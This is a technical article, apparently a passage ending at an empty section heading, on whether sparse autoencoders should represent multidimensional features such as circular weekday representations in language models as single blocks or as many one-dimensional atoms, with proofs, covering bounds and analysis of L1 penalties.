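# Choosing between one multidimensional block and many one-dimensional atoms in sparse dictionaries

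## Two sparse descriptions of the same subspace

Sparse dictionary learning describes each data point as a sum of a few vectors from a long fixed list, called a dictionary. Since about 2023, researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have relied on it to break a network's internal state into parts that a person can name. The method usually treats each part as a single direction, but some parts seem to need two or more. For example, the days of the week lie around a circle in the internal states of several language models. A dictionary can represent such a part as one block of directions that switches on as a unit, or as many single directions that each cover a stretch of the circle. Both can rebuild the data perfectly with the same number of active coefficients, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than accuracy or sparsity.

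### Activations, atoms and blocks

An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one position in its input. Its length, d, is 768 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Individual entries seldom have a clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using a separate direction for each. This works because few features are present on any one input.

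A dictionary makes those directions explicit. It is a list of unit-length vectors, or atoms, and it approximates an activation x as

x ≈ c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + c₃a₃ + …

where the a's are atoms and most of the coefficients c are zero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that produces both the atoms and the coefficients. Its encoder computes c = ReLU(Wx + bias), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its decoder forms the sum. The coefficients of a standard SAE are therefore never negative, and its reconstructions lie in a cone, as Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, point out: the set of all sums of atoms with non-negative weights.

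SAEs are trained to achieve a small squared error with few active atoms. The number of non-zero coefficients is called the L0. Its gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so gradient-based training can't minimise it directly. Many SAEs instead penalise the L1, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the s largest coefficients for each input.

A block is a group of b directions that counts as one unit. An active block can contribute any vector in the subspace that its directions span, so it has b coordinates, each of which can be positive or negative. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) built an SAE of this type in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its TopK rule selects s whole groups for each input without restricting the coordinates inside them.

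Blocks are meant for multidimensional features. The contributions of such a feature fill or curve through a subspace of at least two dimensions, and the feature does not break up into simpler ones. There is a formal test for whether a feature breaks up, based on statistical independence and co-occurrence. A feature's span dimension k is the dimension of the smallest subspace that holds it, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of parameters needed to locate a point on it. A circle has span dimension 2 and intrinsic dimension 1, since one angle is enough to locate a point. A helix also has intrinsic dimension 1, but its span dimension is 3. Bhalla and colleagues found colours along a paraboloid in the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, a surface of intrinsic dimension 2 that does not fit in a plane. A linear dictionary has to cover the span, so k determines how many coefficients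 an exact reconstruction needs.

### A circle inside 768 dimensions

Let u and v be two perpendicular unit vectors in the 768-dimensional activation space, and let a feature contribute the points

x = r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v),

where θ is any angle and r is the feature's strength. With r fixed, these points form a circle around the origin, in a plane that takes up 2 of the 768 dimensions.

The block description has b = 2 and uses u and v as its directions. The coordinates of x are r cos θ and r sin θ, and the error is zero. Any other perpendicular pair in the same plane would work equally well. Rotating the pair changes the coordinates but not the block's subspace, so the block description does not identify any special axes within the plane.

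Two single atoms with non-negative coefficients cover only a wedge of the plane narrower than a half-turn, so most of the circle lies outside it. Many SAEs add a constant vector to every reconstruction, which could shift the circle into the wedge, but both atoms would then have to stay active on every input that lacks the feature to cancel the shift. Four separate atoms, u, −u, v and −v, reconstruct the circle with zero error and an L0 of at most 2. At each angle, at most one atom from each opposite pair is active, and its coefficient is the absolute value of the block's corresponding coordinate.

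These four atoms have no special standing. Take any n atoms in the plane, with n at least 3, such that the gap between neighbouring atoms is always less than 180 degrees. They then span the plane positively, meaning that every point of the plane is a sum of atoms with non-negative weights. A point at angle θ falls between two neighbouring atoms, p at angle α and q at angle β, and

x = r · [sin(β − θ) / sin(β − α)] · p + r · [sin(θ − α) / sin(β − α)] · q.

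Both fractions are non-negative because β − α is less than 180 degrees. They reconstruct x because sin(β − θ) cos α + sin(θ − α) cos β = sin(β − α) cos θ, and the same identity holds with cos α, cos β and cos θ replaced by sines. So each such set of atoms reconstructs the whole circle with zero error and at most two active coefficients. Rotating the set by a fraction of a degree or adding an atom gives another dictionary that is just as good, so there are infinitely many such dictionaries.

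Here are four of these descriptions for the point at θ = 40 degrees and r = 1:

| Description | Directions in the dictionary | Non-zero coefficients | Active units | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One block on u and v | 2 | 0.77 and 0.64 | 1 block | 0 |
| Atoms u, −u, v, −v | 4 | 0.77 and 0.64 | 2 atoms | 0 |
| Three atoms, 120 degrees apart | 3 | 1.14 and 0.74 | 2 atoms | 0 |
| 24 atoms, 15 degrees apart | 24 | 0.34 and 0.67 | 2 atoms | 0 |

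The tie is only in error and L0. The coefficients differ in size from row to row, which affects an L1 penalty. The tie also depends on θ taking a continuous range of values. Each atom covers one ray from the origin, so n atoms can represent points with a single coefficient at no more than n angles and need two coefficients at all others. If the data sat at only seven angles, one for each day of the week, seven atoms at those angles would reconstruct every point with an L0 of 1, which is lower than the block's L0 at the same error.

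An SAE, however, has to compute its coefficients with one linear layer and a ReLU. In the formula, the coefficient of p follows one linear rule between p and q and another between p and its other neighbour. A single ReLU unit has only one linear rule, so it can reproduce the formula only where the two neighbours of p point in opposite directions. The three atoms at 120 degrees fail this condition, but any two non-parallel directions in the plane, together with their opposites, satisfy it. Infinitely many exact dictionaries therefore remain possible with a standard encoder, although most of those in the larger family would need a better one. Bhalla and colleagues discuss this kind of shortfall, between an ideal sparse code and what a trained encoder produces, as the amortization gap.

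### The general statement

For a feature of span dimension k, the tie follows from Carathéodory's theorem for cones. The theorem states that if a vector in a k-dimensional space is a sum of atoms with non-negative weights, then it can be written as such a sum using at most k of those atoms.

To prove this, take a way of writing x as a non-negative sum of the atoms that uses the fewest positive coefficients, and suppose it has more than k of them. More than k vectors in a k-dimensional space are linearly dependent, so there are numbers λⱼ, not all zero, for which the sum of λⱼaⱼ over these active atoms is zero. At least one λⱼ is positive, after reversing all the signs if necessary. Replacing each coefficient cⱼ by cⱼ − tλⱼ leaves the sum equal to x for every t. Increase t from zero until the first coefficient reaches zero. The others are still non-negative, so x now has a representation with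 fewer active atoms, which is a contradiction. Therefore k atoms are enough.

Any set of atoms that positively spans the k-dimensional subspace thus reconstructs every point in it with zero error and an L0 of at most k, the same as a block with k coordinates. The smallest such set has k + 1 atoms, such as three in a plane or four in three dimensions pointing at the corners of a tetrahedron, and there is no upper limit on the number of atoms. If the feature fills its subspace, no finite dictionary can reconstruct it exactly with fewer than k active atoms, and the dictionary needs more atoms as the permitted error shrinks.

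Real activations contain several features at once, but the description is a sum, so the argument applies to each feature separately. An activation with ten active two-dimensional features takes at most twenty coefficients, whether the dictionary holds blocks or atoms.

This tie is consistent with known results on the uniqueness of sparse dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary of the same size and with the same limit s on active atoms rebuilds the data exactly. The theorem applies only to dictionaries in which any 2s atoms are linearly independent. With s = 2 that means any four atoms, and even three atoms in one plane are dependent. A dictionary that meets the condition can therefore have at most two atoms in the plane of the circle, and these cover only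 a wedge of it. A network that holds a full circle around the origin falls outside the theorem's assumptions.

### What counts as one unit

Whether the two descriptions are equally sparse depends on what is counted. Both use two active coefficients for a point on the circle. If a block counts as one unit, the block description uses one active unit and the single-atom description uses two, so the block looks twice as sparse. The block needs two directions in the dictionary, while the single atoms need n.

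Comparing a block SAE with an ordinary SAE is not neutral whether the experiment matches the number of blocks to the number of atoms or matches the number of coefficients. Suppose the block SAE keeps ten blocks of two directions and the ordinary SAE keeps ten atoms. The block SAE then has twenty coefficients and the ordinary SAE has ten, so a lower error for the block SAE would show little. Letting the ordinary SAE keep twenty atoms equalizes the coefficients, but it then makes twenty separate choices of direction, while the block SAE makes ten choices of plane.

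It also helps to split the choice between blocks and atoms into three separate questions:

- Which subspace does the feature occupy?
- What block size is right?
- Which directions belong together in a block, that is, what is the partition?

For the circle, reconstruction and L0 do determine the subspace. Any finite dictionary that reconstructs every point exactly with at most two coefficients must contain two atoms that span the circle's plane. Two atoms span at most a plane, and unless it is the circle's own plane, it meets the circle in at most two points. The finitely many pairs that don't span the circle's plane can therefore reconstruct only finitely many points, so atoms in that plane must reconstruct the rest. Anyone who knows which atoms belong to the feature can use them to identify the plane, whichever of the infinitely many possible dictionaries training produced.

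One two-dimensional block and several one-dimensional atoms fit the same subspace with equal error and the same number of coefficients, so neither measure can determine the block size.

With two features, there is more than one way to group the directions into blocks. Suppose one circle lies in the plane of u₁ and v₁ and another in the plane of u₂ and v₂. The correct partition pairs u₁ with v₁ and u₂ with v₂. A wrong partition that pairs u₁ with u₂ and v₁ with v₂ covers the same four-dimensional subspace with the same block size. When both circles are active, each partition uses two blocks and four coordinates. When only the first circle is active, the correct partition needs one block and the wrong one needs two, but the number of nonzero coefficients is the same under both. The number of active blocks can therefore reveal a wrong partition if the features sometimes occur separately.

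### How the problem arose

The problem first appeared when Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing width on a one-layer transformer and found that one feature in a small dictionary became several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. With 512 atoms, there was one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 atoms there were three, one responding mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. Their main conjecture was that a network has a definite set of narrow features, which small dictionaries summarize coarsely. They also suggested that some features might be manifolds with no unique description by finitely many one-dimensional features, which might explain why the splitting continued.

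In early 2024, a participant in an online forum discussion argued that, in the limit of unlimited width and data, an SAE could assign one latent to every input direction and achieve perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity while discarding all the structure in the data. Another participant objected that a single encoder layer could not keep the latents for neighbouring directions inactive unless all inputs had the same magnitude. The objection is correct for SAEs with one encoder layer, but it does not show that error and sparsity are adequate criteria, since it concerns what the encoder can compute, not which dictionary describes the network correctly.

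Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defined the manifolds and found examples. They clustered the atoms of SAEs trained on GPT-2 by the similarity of their directions and examined what each cluster reconstructed on its own. Some clusters produced circles of weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. In their explanation, one circle takes up many atoms because two atoms spanning it would both have to be active, which a sparsity penalty discourages. This is incomplete if sparsity is measured by L0 alone, because on a continuous circle a larger set of atoms also needs two active at nearly every angle. The explanation works if some error is acceptable, if the data cluster at a few angles, or if the penalty depends on the size of the coefficients. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) met the last condition in *Understanding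 sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, where they trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on a plain circle. As the number of latents rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the SAEs tiled the circle more finely, with each latent active on its own arc, and the total loss fell slightly.

Chris Olah responded to Engels and colleagues in a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He argued that the phrase "linear representation" had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale as vectors do. A circle can satisfy the second claim without the first. Each ray from the origin through the circle has a fixed meaning and behaves like a one-dimensional feature, but the rays "aren't privileged", and counting each as a feature would give infinitely many. Olah then asked what distinguishes a multidimensional feature from a collection of one-dimensional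 features that occur together. He thought continuity would be some evidence for a multidimensional feature, for instance if a network placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Bhalla and colleagues later named three outcomes that an SAE can produce. In capture, a small fixed set of atoms spans the whole feature. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language companion to their paper, compares such a set to a coordinate system. In shattering, nearly disjoint sets of atoms cover different parts of the feature. In dilution, many redundant atoms with overlapping ranges share the feature. Their formal definition of capture allows at most k atoms, which is too strict for a circle around the origin, because covering the circle takes at least k + 1 atoms if coefficients cannot be negative. They also suggest that SAEs trained from different random starting points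 may learn different features because many tilings are equivalent. The exact tie makes that plausible for features that are multidimensional, but it is less clear how many features are. Peng and colleagues, working with two text-embedding models, report that many features of small SAEs reappear in every larger one, which is hard to reconcile with splitting being the rule.

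## How many one-dimensional atoms it takes to replace a subspace

Matching a block exactly can take up to k active one-dimensional atoms for a feature of span dimension k. Fewer may be available, since a TopK SAE shares its active atoms among all the features present on an input. Anyone who counts a block as one unit may also want to compare it with one active atom rather than k. With fewer than k active atoms, a feature that fills its subspace always leaves some error, and reducing that error requires a larger dictionary. Below, s is the number of atoms active for the one feature under discussion, and ε is the permitted error.

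### One active atom on a circle

If only one atom can be active, with a coefficient of either sign, each atom covers a whole line through the origin. For a point on the previous section's circle of radius r, at angle φ from the nearest line, the best coefficient projects the point onto that line and leaves an error of r sin φ. The gaps between n lines add up to 180 degrees, so at least one gap is 180/n degrees or wider, and the point in its middle is at least 90/n degrees from every line. With equal spacing, no point is farther than 90/n degrees from the nearest line, so the smallest possible worst-case error, relative to r, is sin(90°/n).

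In a standard SAE, each atom covers only a ray. The gaps between n rays add up to 360 degrees, and the worst relative error becomes sin(π/n). Keeping the worst error to 5% takes 32 signed directions or 63 rays. Keeping it to 1% takes 158 signed directions or 315 rays, while the block needs only two directions and has no error.

These figures are for the worst point on the circle, whereas SAE training minimises the mean squared error. If the angles are evenly distributed, the root-mean-square error is smaller than the worst error by a factor of about √3, so 19 signed directions or 37 rays are enough for 5%. More importantly, 5% is a strict standard. Researchers often report the share of variance that an SAE explains, which depends on the squared error, so a 5% error leaves only 0.25% of the variance unexplained. Six rays already explain 91% of the circle's variance, and the number of atoms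 becomes large only when the reconstruction has to be accurate.

### The covering theorem

Dalili and Mahdavi proved a bound for subspaces of any dimension. They asked for the smallest number n of unit directions such that every value of the feature with length r lies within ε of the span of at most s of them. For s below k, they showed that

n ≥ C · (r/ε)^((k − s)/s),

where C depends on k, on s and on how much of its subspace the feature fills, but not on ε. Once s reaches k, the count drops to k, because any k independent directions in the subspace reconstruct every point exactly. The theorem allows coefficients of either sign. Forbidding negative coefficients only reduces what the atoms can reach, so the lower bound also holds for standard SAEs, but an exact reconstruction of a feature that surrounds the origin then takes k + 1 atoms.

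The exponent (k − s)/s falls quickly as s rises:

| Active atoms s | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | exact with 2 atoms | 1/2 | 3 |
| 3 | exact with 2 atoms | exact with 3 atoms | 5/3 |
| 4 | exact with 2 atoms | exact with 3 atoms | 1 |
| 7 | exact with 2 atoms | exact with 3 atoms | 1/7 |
| 8 | exact with 2 atoms | exact with 3 atoms | exact with 8 atoms |

For an eight-dimensional feature, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of atoms by 128 with one active atom, by 8 with two, by 2 with four, and by about 1.1 with seven.

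The proof compares areas. Any s atoms span a subspace W of at most s dimensions. Projecting W onto the feature's k-dimensional subspace never moves it further from the feature's points, so we can assume W lies in that subspace. The points of the unit sphere within ε/r of W then form a tube around it. The tube is thin in the k − s directions perpendicular to W, so its area is at most a constant times (ε/r)^(k − s). There are at most s · n^s ways to choose the active atoms, and the tubes for these choices must together cover the feature's part of the sphere, which has a fixed positive area. So n^s is at least a constant times (r/ε)^(k − s), and taking the s-th root gives the theorem. The root explains why a larger s helps so much. Each atom can take part in many combinations, so the number of tubes grows much faster than the dictionary.

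For k = 3 and a 5% error, one signed atom covers two small caps at opposite ends of the sphere. Together they make up about 1/800 of its surface, so a dictionary with one active atom needs at least 800 atoms. Two atoms span a plane, and the points within 5% of a plane form a band with exactly 5% of the surface. Covering the sphere takes at least twenty such bands. Six atoms form only fifteen pairs, so a dictionary with two active atoms needs at least seven. With three active atoms, a dictionary of three is enough for zero error.

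The same calculation for k = 8 gives more than 4.3 billion atoms with one active, at least nine with seven active, and eight with eight active. Dalili and Mahdavi describe the required number of atoms as exponential in the feature's dimension. That is correct for a fixed s, but most of the increase occurs at very small values of s, and few extra atoms are needed when s is only one or two below k. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on whether training leads SAEs to use one atom at a time, which is determined by the penalty rather than by geometry.

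Dalili and Mahdavi trained SAEs with 24,576 atoms on GPT-2. Even if one of these SAEs used all its atoms to tile a single eight-dimensional feature, with only one active at a time, its worst relative error would be at least 28%.

### Sphere covering and vector quantization

The lower bound has the right exponent, at least when s divides k. We can divide the k-dimensional subspace into s perpendicular pieces of k/s dimensions each, and give each piece its own atoms, of which one may be active. If the relative error within every piece is at most ε/r, then so is the total relative error, because squared errors in perpendicular pieces add up. Each piece takes a number of atoms proportional to (r/ε)^(k/s − 1), which matches the lower bound's exponent of (k − s)/s. For example, an eight-dimensional feature with four active atoms divides into four planes. Each plane takes 32 signed directions for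 a 5% error, so 128 atoms are enough.

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2018), in *On the Minimal Overcompleteness Allowing Universal Sparse Representation*, had already studied the case in which the data fill the entire sphere. They proved lower and upper bounds with explicit constants, both with the exponent k/s − 1. The upper bound covers s up to k/3, with k/s rounded up to a whole number. They also considered requiring a small error only with high probability, which allows larger errors on rare vectors. In high dimensions this lowers their upper bound by a factor of about (k/s) log(k/s) but leaves the exponent unchanged, so the steep growth does not come from a few rare vectors.

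With one active atom, the problem is vector quantization, a classical data compression method that replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook and transmits only that entry's number. A good codebook for vectors of length r is a set of points whose surrounding caps cover the sphere. Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, start from a covering lemma by Wyner, which implies that in a high dimension k, about (r/ε)^k entries are enough to put every such vector within ε of an entry.

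Jeong and Kim then use the same codebook repeatedly. They approximate the vector by the best scaled entry, then approximate the remaining error in the same way, and so on. Each round multiplies the relative error by the same factor, so an error of 10% per round becomes 0.1^s after s rounds. A final error of ε therefore requires a codebook of only about (r/ε)^(k/s) entries, which is close to the theorem's count when k is much larger than s. They also give a lower bound on the average error, which they credit mainly to Fletcher and colleagues. For a fixed s and a large k, its exponent is exactly (k − s)/s, so the exponent predates SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi extended it to features that occupy a subspace of a larger activation space and fill only part of the sphere in it.

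The area count is also a fair estimate of the number of atoms needed. Caps must overlap to leave no gaps, and the covering density measures this overlap as the total area of the caps divided by the area of the sphere. *On some covering problems in geometry* (2014) gives a general upper bound on the density of the best covering, which is about 53 for the sphere in eight dimensions. The number of rays needed is therefore at most about 53 times the area count, which is a small factor next to counts in the billions.

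### Features that escape the bound

The theorem assumes what Dalili and Mahdavi call local richness. The feature must take every value of length r whose direction lies within some angle ρ of a central direction or its opposite, so it has to fill a patch of the sphere, however small. The permitted error must also be below r sin ρ, since otherwise a single atom through the centre of the patch would be accurate enough for all of it.

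A feature with finitely many values, such as the seven weekdays, fails this condition and needs at most one atom per value, whatever k is. The proof does not apply because separate points have no area for the tubes to cover. If the values are closely spaced, the feature behaves like a continuous one until ε is about as small as the spacing. For example, a hundred years placed evenly around a circle need 50 rays for a 5% error, because a ray midway between two neighbouring years is close enough to both. The continuous circle needs 63. As the allowed error shrinks, the count for the continuous circle grows without limit, but the years never need more than 100 rays.

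A curve that does not fill its span also needs fewer atoms than its span dimension suggests. A helix spans three dimensions, but the directions from the origin to its points trace only a curve on the sphere. With one active atom, the number of atoms therefore grows in proportion to r/ε, as it does for the circle, rather than (r/ε)². Dalili and Mahdavi sometimes call k the intrinsic dimension, which can suggest that their exponent applies to any feature with a k-dimensional span, but it applies only if the feature varies in all k dimensions at once.

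There is little evidence on whether features in language models are locally rich. Dalili and Mahdavi collected 726 contributions that an SAE reconstructed for time-related words in GPT-2, and found that ten dimensions accounted for 90% of their variance. When they approximated each contribution with the best single choice among n time-related decoder directions, the largest error fell slowly as n grew. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies that for k = 10 and s = 1, halving the error takes at least about 512 times as many atoms. But the error would also fall slowly if the decoder directions covered the data poorly. They estimated ρ using a high percentile of the angles in the sample, which measures how widely the contributions spread, but a few well-separated points could spread just as widely.

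### Several features and noise

The other features present in an activation blur the one under study. Suppose at most m features are active, none with a contribution longer than r, and the noise has length at most η. Let μ be the largest cosine between a direction in one feature's subspace and a direction in another's. Each of the other features then adds at most μr within the subspace of interest. Dalili and Mahdavi show that the theorem still holds if ε is replaced by

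ε + μmr + η.

With ε and η both at 5% of r, μ = 0.01 and m = 5, the effective error is 15% of r. This weakens the bound, and there is no bound if the error reaches r sin ρ. The bound also requires every value of the feature to occur in at least one input that meets these conditions.

The most restrictive requirement concerns s, which in this version of the theorem counts all the atoms active on the input, including those that reconstruct the other features. With five active features, a dictionary will normally use at least five atoms, so the exponent for an eight-dimensional feature is at most 3/5. Dalili and Mahdavi's main comparison on GPT-2 used an L0 of 120, so in that setting the extended theorem applies only to features of more than 120 dimensions.

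The calculation is more useful when the dictionary keeps separate atoms for each feature, because the single-feature bound then applies to each feature with its own number of active atoms. Suppose ten active circles share fifteen active atoms, when reconstructing them all exactly would take twenty. If each circle gets at least one atom, at least five get only one and have to be tiled. The theorem bounds how many atoms are needed to tile each circle, but it does not determine which circles the SAE will tile.

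### The number of samples

More atoms may also require more training data, which is slow to produce because every activation requires running the language model. Dalili and Mahdavi found that, on Mistral-7B, producing the activations for a million tokens took about 25 times as long as training their block SAE on them.

They compared two quantities for a single feature whose values are evenly distributed over the whole sphere. One is the number of samples N needed before every atom of a tiled dictionary has been the nearest atom at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which the last few coupons take longest to find. For a success probability of 1 − δ,

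N ≥ (n − 1) · ln(n(1 − δ)/δ),

which grows like n log n. The other is a number of samples that is enough to estimate the subspace to within ε, by taking the k directions in which the samples vary most:

N = 128 · k² · ln(2d/δ) · (r/ε)².

The latter grows only with the square of k, while n can grow exponentially with k. For k = 8, an error of 5%, δ = 0.05 and d = 768, the tiled dictionary needs about 110 billion samples, but 34 million are enough for the subspace. For the circle, however, the formulas give only 199 samples for the 32 signed directions and 2.1 million for the plane.

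This reversal shows that the formulas are not directly comparable. The n log n figure is a minimum for samples drawn independently at random, while the subspace figure is a very loose guarantee. The samples here contain no noise and all come from the same feature, so any k linearly independent samples span the subspace exactly, and two are enough for the plane of the circle. The subspace therefore has a much larger advantage than the formulas suggest, but only because this setting leaves out the hard part of the problem. With real activations, a method has to find out which samples contain the feature and separate it from everything else in them. Neither formula accounts for this work.

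The n log n figure applies to a dictionary whose atoms are already fixed, so it does not measure the data needed to train the SAE. Seeing an atom's region once is not enough to learn the atom well, and it is not always necessary. Training can ignore a region that almost never occurs, because that region contributes little to the average error. A method that had already estimated the subspace could also place evenly spaced atoms in it without further samples. The large number of samples therefore comes from learning each atom separately from its own examples, and it shrinks along with n when more atoms may be active at once.

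## What penalties on single atoms prefer

When k atoms can be active for a feature of span dimension k, infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct the feature exactly, and the training objective determines which of them an SAE moves towards. A TopK SAE with enough active atoms has the same loss with any of these dictionaries, but an L1 penalty varies between them because it depends on the size of the coefficients.

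### The L1 of a circle

Every atom has length 1, so a sum of atoms with non-negative coefficients can't be longer than the sum of the coefficients. The L1 norm of a code that reconstructs x exactly is therefore at least the length of x. It equals that length only if every active atom points in the direction of x.

Take a circle of radius 1 and n evenly spaced rays, with a gap of δ = 2π/n between neighbours. A point at angle t past one atom has the coefficients sin(δ − t)/sin δ and sin t/sin δ on its two neighbours. These add up to

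cos(t − δ/2) / cos(δ/2),

which is 1 at either atom and largest midway between them. The integral of cos(t − δ/2) over the gap is 2 sin(δ/2), so the average over the gap, and hence over the circle, is

mean L1 = tan(δ/2) / (δ/2) = tan(π/n) / (π/n).

| Atoms n | Mean L1 | Excess over the minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | 0.654 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.273 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.055 |
| 12 | 1.023 | 0.023 |
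| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |
| 48 | 1.001 | 0.001 |

Adding atoms therefore always lowers L1, but with quickly diminishing returns. For large n, the mean L1 exceeds its limit of 1 by about 3.3/n², so doubling the number of atoms removes three quarters of the excess, and one further atom lowers L1 by only about 6.6/n³. Going from 4 atoms to 8 lowers the mean L1 by 0.218. The next 16 atoms lower it by 0.049, and all atoms after the 24th can lower it by at most 0.006 in total. This fits the slight fall in loss that Michaud and colleagues saw on a circle as their SAEs grew from 4 to 24 latents. The limit of 1 is the Euclidean length of x, which is also the group-norm penalty for a single block with perpendicular directions.

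L1 also differs between dictionaries of the same size. With unequal gaps, the mean L1 is the sum of tan(δ/2) over all the gaps, divided by π. The tangent curves upwards, so equal gaps give the smallest sum. If the data's angles are evenly distributed, minimizing L1 therefore fixes the spacing of the atoms but not their common rotation.

Adding atoms can lower the mean L1 further in higher dimensions, but this takes many more atoms. A dictionary of k perpendicular directions and their opposites has a mean L1 on the sphere of 1.5 for k = 3 and 2.33 for k = 8, while the minimum stays at 1. The excess over 1 grows with the square of the angle between a point and the atoms around it. With n atoms, that angle shrinks as n^(−1/(k − 1)), so the excess falls as n^(−2/(k − 1)). Halving the excess takes about 1.4 times as many atoms on a circle and about 11 times as many for k = 8.

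### Why a basis is unstable under L1

An SAE trained with an L1 penalty doesn't reconstruct exactly, because it accepts some error in return for smaller coefficients. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that more atoms still help in that setting. They considered a single feature whose values are spread evenly over a sphere of radius r in its k-dimensional subspace. For each input x, they took the smallest possible value of

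½ · ‖x − (c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + …)‖² + λ · (|c₁| + |c₂| + …),

where λ is the strength of the penalty and the coefficients can have either sign. The average over all inputs is the risk of the dictionary. Their argument starts from a dictionary of k perpendicular atoms, which spans the subspace and could reconstruct every input exactly.

When the atoms are perpendicular, each coefficient can be optimized separately. The best coefficient is the coordinate of x along that atom moved towards zero by λ, or zero if the coordinate is smaller than λ in absolute value. For example, with k = 2, r = 1 and λ = 0.1, the point at 45 degrees has both coordinates equal to 0.707, so both coefficients are 0.607.

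This shrinkage leaves a residual of size λ in every coordinate, with the same sign as the coordinate. In the example the residual is (0.1, 0.1), which points along the diagonal and has length 0.141. In general its length is λ√k.

An atom added along the diagonal lies in the same subspace, so it doesn't extend what the dictionary can reconstruct. Giving it a small coefficient t changes the error term by −0.141t + t²/2 and adds 0.1t to the penalty. The total falls because 0.141 is larger than 0.1. The best t is 0.041, which lowers the loss on this input by 0.00086 if the other coefficients stay fixed.

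The same reasoning works for any new unit direction in the subspace that is not one of the original atoms or its opposite. Let w be its vector of coordinates in the original basis, and ‖w‖₁ the sum of their absolute values. On inputs whose coordinates are all larger than λ and match the signs of w, the inner product of the residual and the new atom is λ‖w‖₁. A unit vector with at least two non-zero coordinates always has ‖w‖₁ above 1, so the inner product exceeds λ and the new atom is worth using. On all other inputs its coefficient can be zero, so it never does harm. The risk therefore falls by at least

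(λ²/2) · (‖w‖₁ − 1)² · P,

where P is the probability of an input with matching signs and large enough coordinates. Such inputs exist if λ is less than r/√k.

For k = 2, r = 1 and λ = 0.1, the best new direction is a diagonal, with ‖w‖₁ = 1.414. The suitable inputs cover 78.5 of the 360 degrees, so P = 0.218. The guaranteed gain is then about 0.00019, which is only 0.16% of the two-atom basis's risk of 0.1175.

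The true gain is much larger than the bound, which keeps the old coefficients fixed and counts only one quadrant, although a signed atom also helps in the opposite one. If all the coefficients can adjust, the code for the point at 45 degrees uses only the diagonal atom, and the loss there falls from 0.131 to 0.095. Averaged over the circle, the risk falls by 0.0089, about 48 times the bound and nearly 8% of the total. Adding the other diagonal lowers the risk to 0.0997, and using twelve evenly spaced signed atoms, which cover the same directions as 24 rays, lowers it to 0.0955. With unlimited atoms the risk approaches 0.0950, so here too most of the benefit comes from the first few extra atoms.

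Real SAEs have a fixed width, so a better test is what happens to spare atoms. Suppose the extra atoms are exact copies of the original k. Dividing a coefficient between two identical atoms leaves the L1 penalty unchanged. Dalili and Mahdavi showed that such a dictionary is still not a local minimum, because rotating one copy by an arbitrarily small angle towards the other directions lowers the risk while the original basis stays in place. The rotated copy is closer to the inputs on one side, and the original is still available for the inputs on the other side. In the two-dimensional example, a rotation of one degree lowers the risk by about 0.0004. The gain is roughly proportional to the angle for small rotations, so training with optimal codes would not get stuck at the duplicated basis.

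The proof applies only to L1 with optimal codes. Because of the amortization gap, the risk is only a lower bound on the loss of an SAE with the same decoder, so a new atom may lower the risk without lowering the SAE's loss. Dalili and Mahdavi also state that the analysis does not show that TopK training must split a feature. When s is at least k, the TopK objective has no shrinkage and leaves no residual for a new atom to reduce.

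### One atom per ray

A dictionary with more than two atoms might be stable. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) showed that for L1 with non-negative coefficients and an unlimited number of atoms, there is a global optimum in which at most one atom is active on any input. This follows from the same inequality as for the circle: whenever two atoms with different directions reconstruct an input together, one atom aligned with the sum of their contributions gives the same reconstruction at a lower L1.

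This takes one atom for each ray on which the data lie. Dorrell draws the rays from the constant vector that the SAE adds to every reconstruction, and excludes inputs within λ of that vector because leaving them unencoded gives a lower loss. A one-dimensional feature that varies only in strength therefore needs one atom, or two if it takes both signs. The points on a continuous circle lie on infinitely many rays, so no finite dictionary is optimal for it.

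Dorrell also derived a test for whether a new atom would help. A locally optimal dictionary is globally optimal, and gains nothing from new atoms, if no residual is longer than λ. With n evenly spaced rays on a circle, the residual of a point that activates two neighbours has length λ/cos(π/n). This always exceeds λ, so the dictionary never passes the test, but the excess falls from 41% with four rays to 8% with eight and less than 1% with 24.

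Real training sets are finite, so with unlimited atoms the optimum gives every training input its own atom unless several inputs lie on the same ray, much as the participant in the 2024 forum discussion had feared. Real SAEs have far fewer atoms than training inputs and can't reach this optimum, so it shows only the direction in which L1 pushes them as they widen.

L1 penalties can also favor splitting when features are truly one-dimensional. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 are active together. Separate atoms give an L1 penalty of 2, and one atom aligned with the sum gives 1.41, so a wide enough dictionary can lower its penalty by adding an atom for the combination. Dorrell also shows that an optimal dictionary can't contain an atom for "labrador" that is active only when a separate atom for "dog" is active. It has to replace them with atoms that don't depend on each other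 in this way, such as one for each breed. Splitting under L1 is therefore weak evidence for a hidden subspace, because combinations and hierarchies of one-dimensional features can produce it too.

### When the penalty counts active atoms

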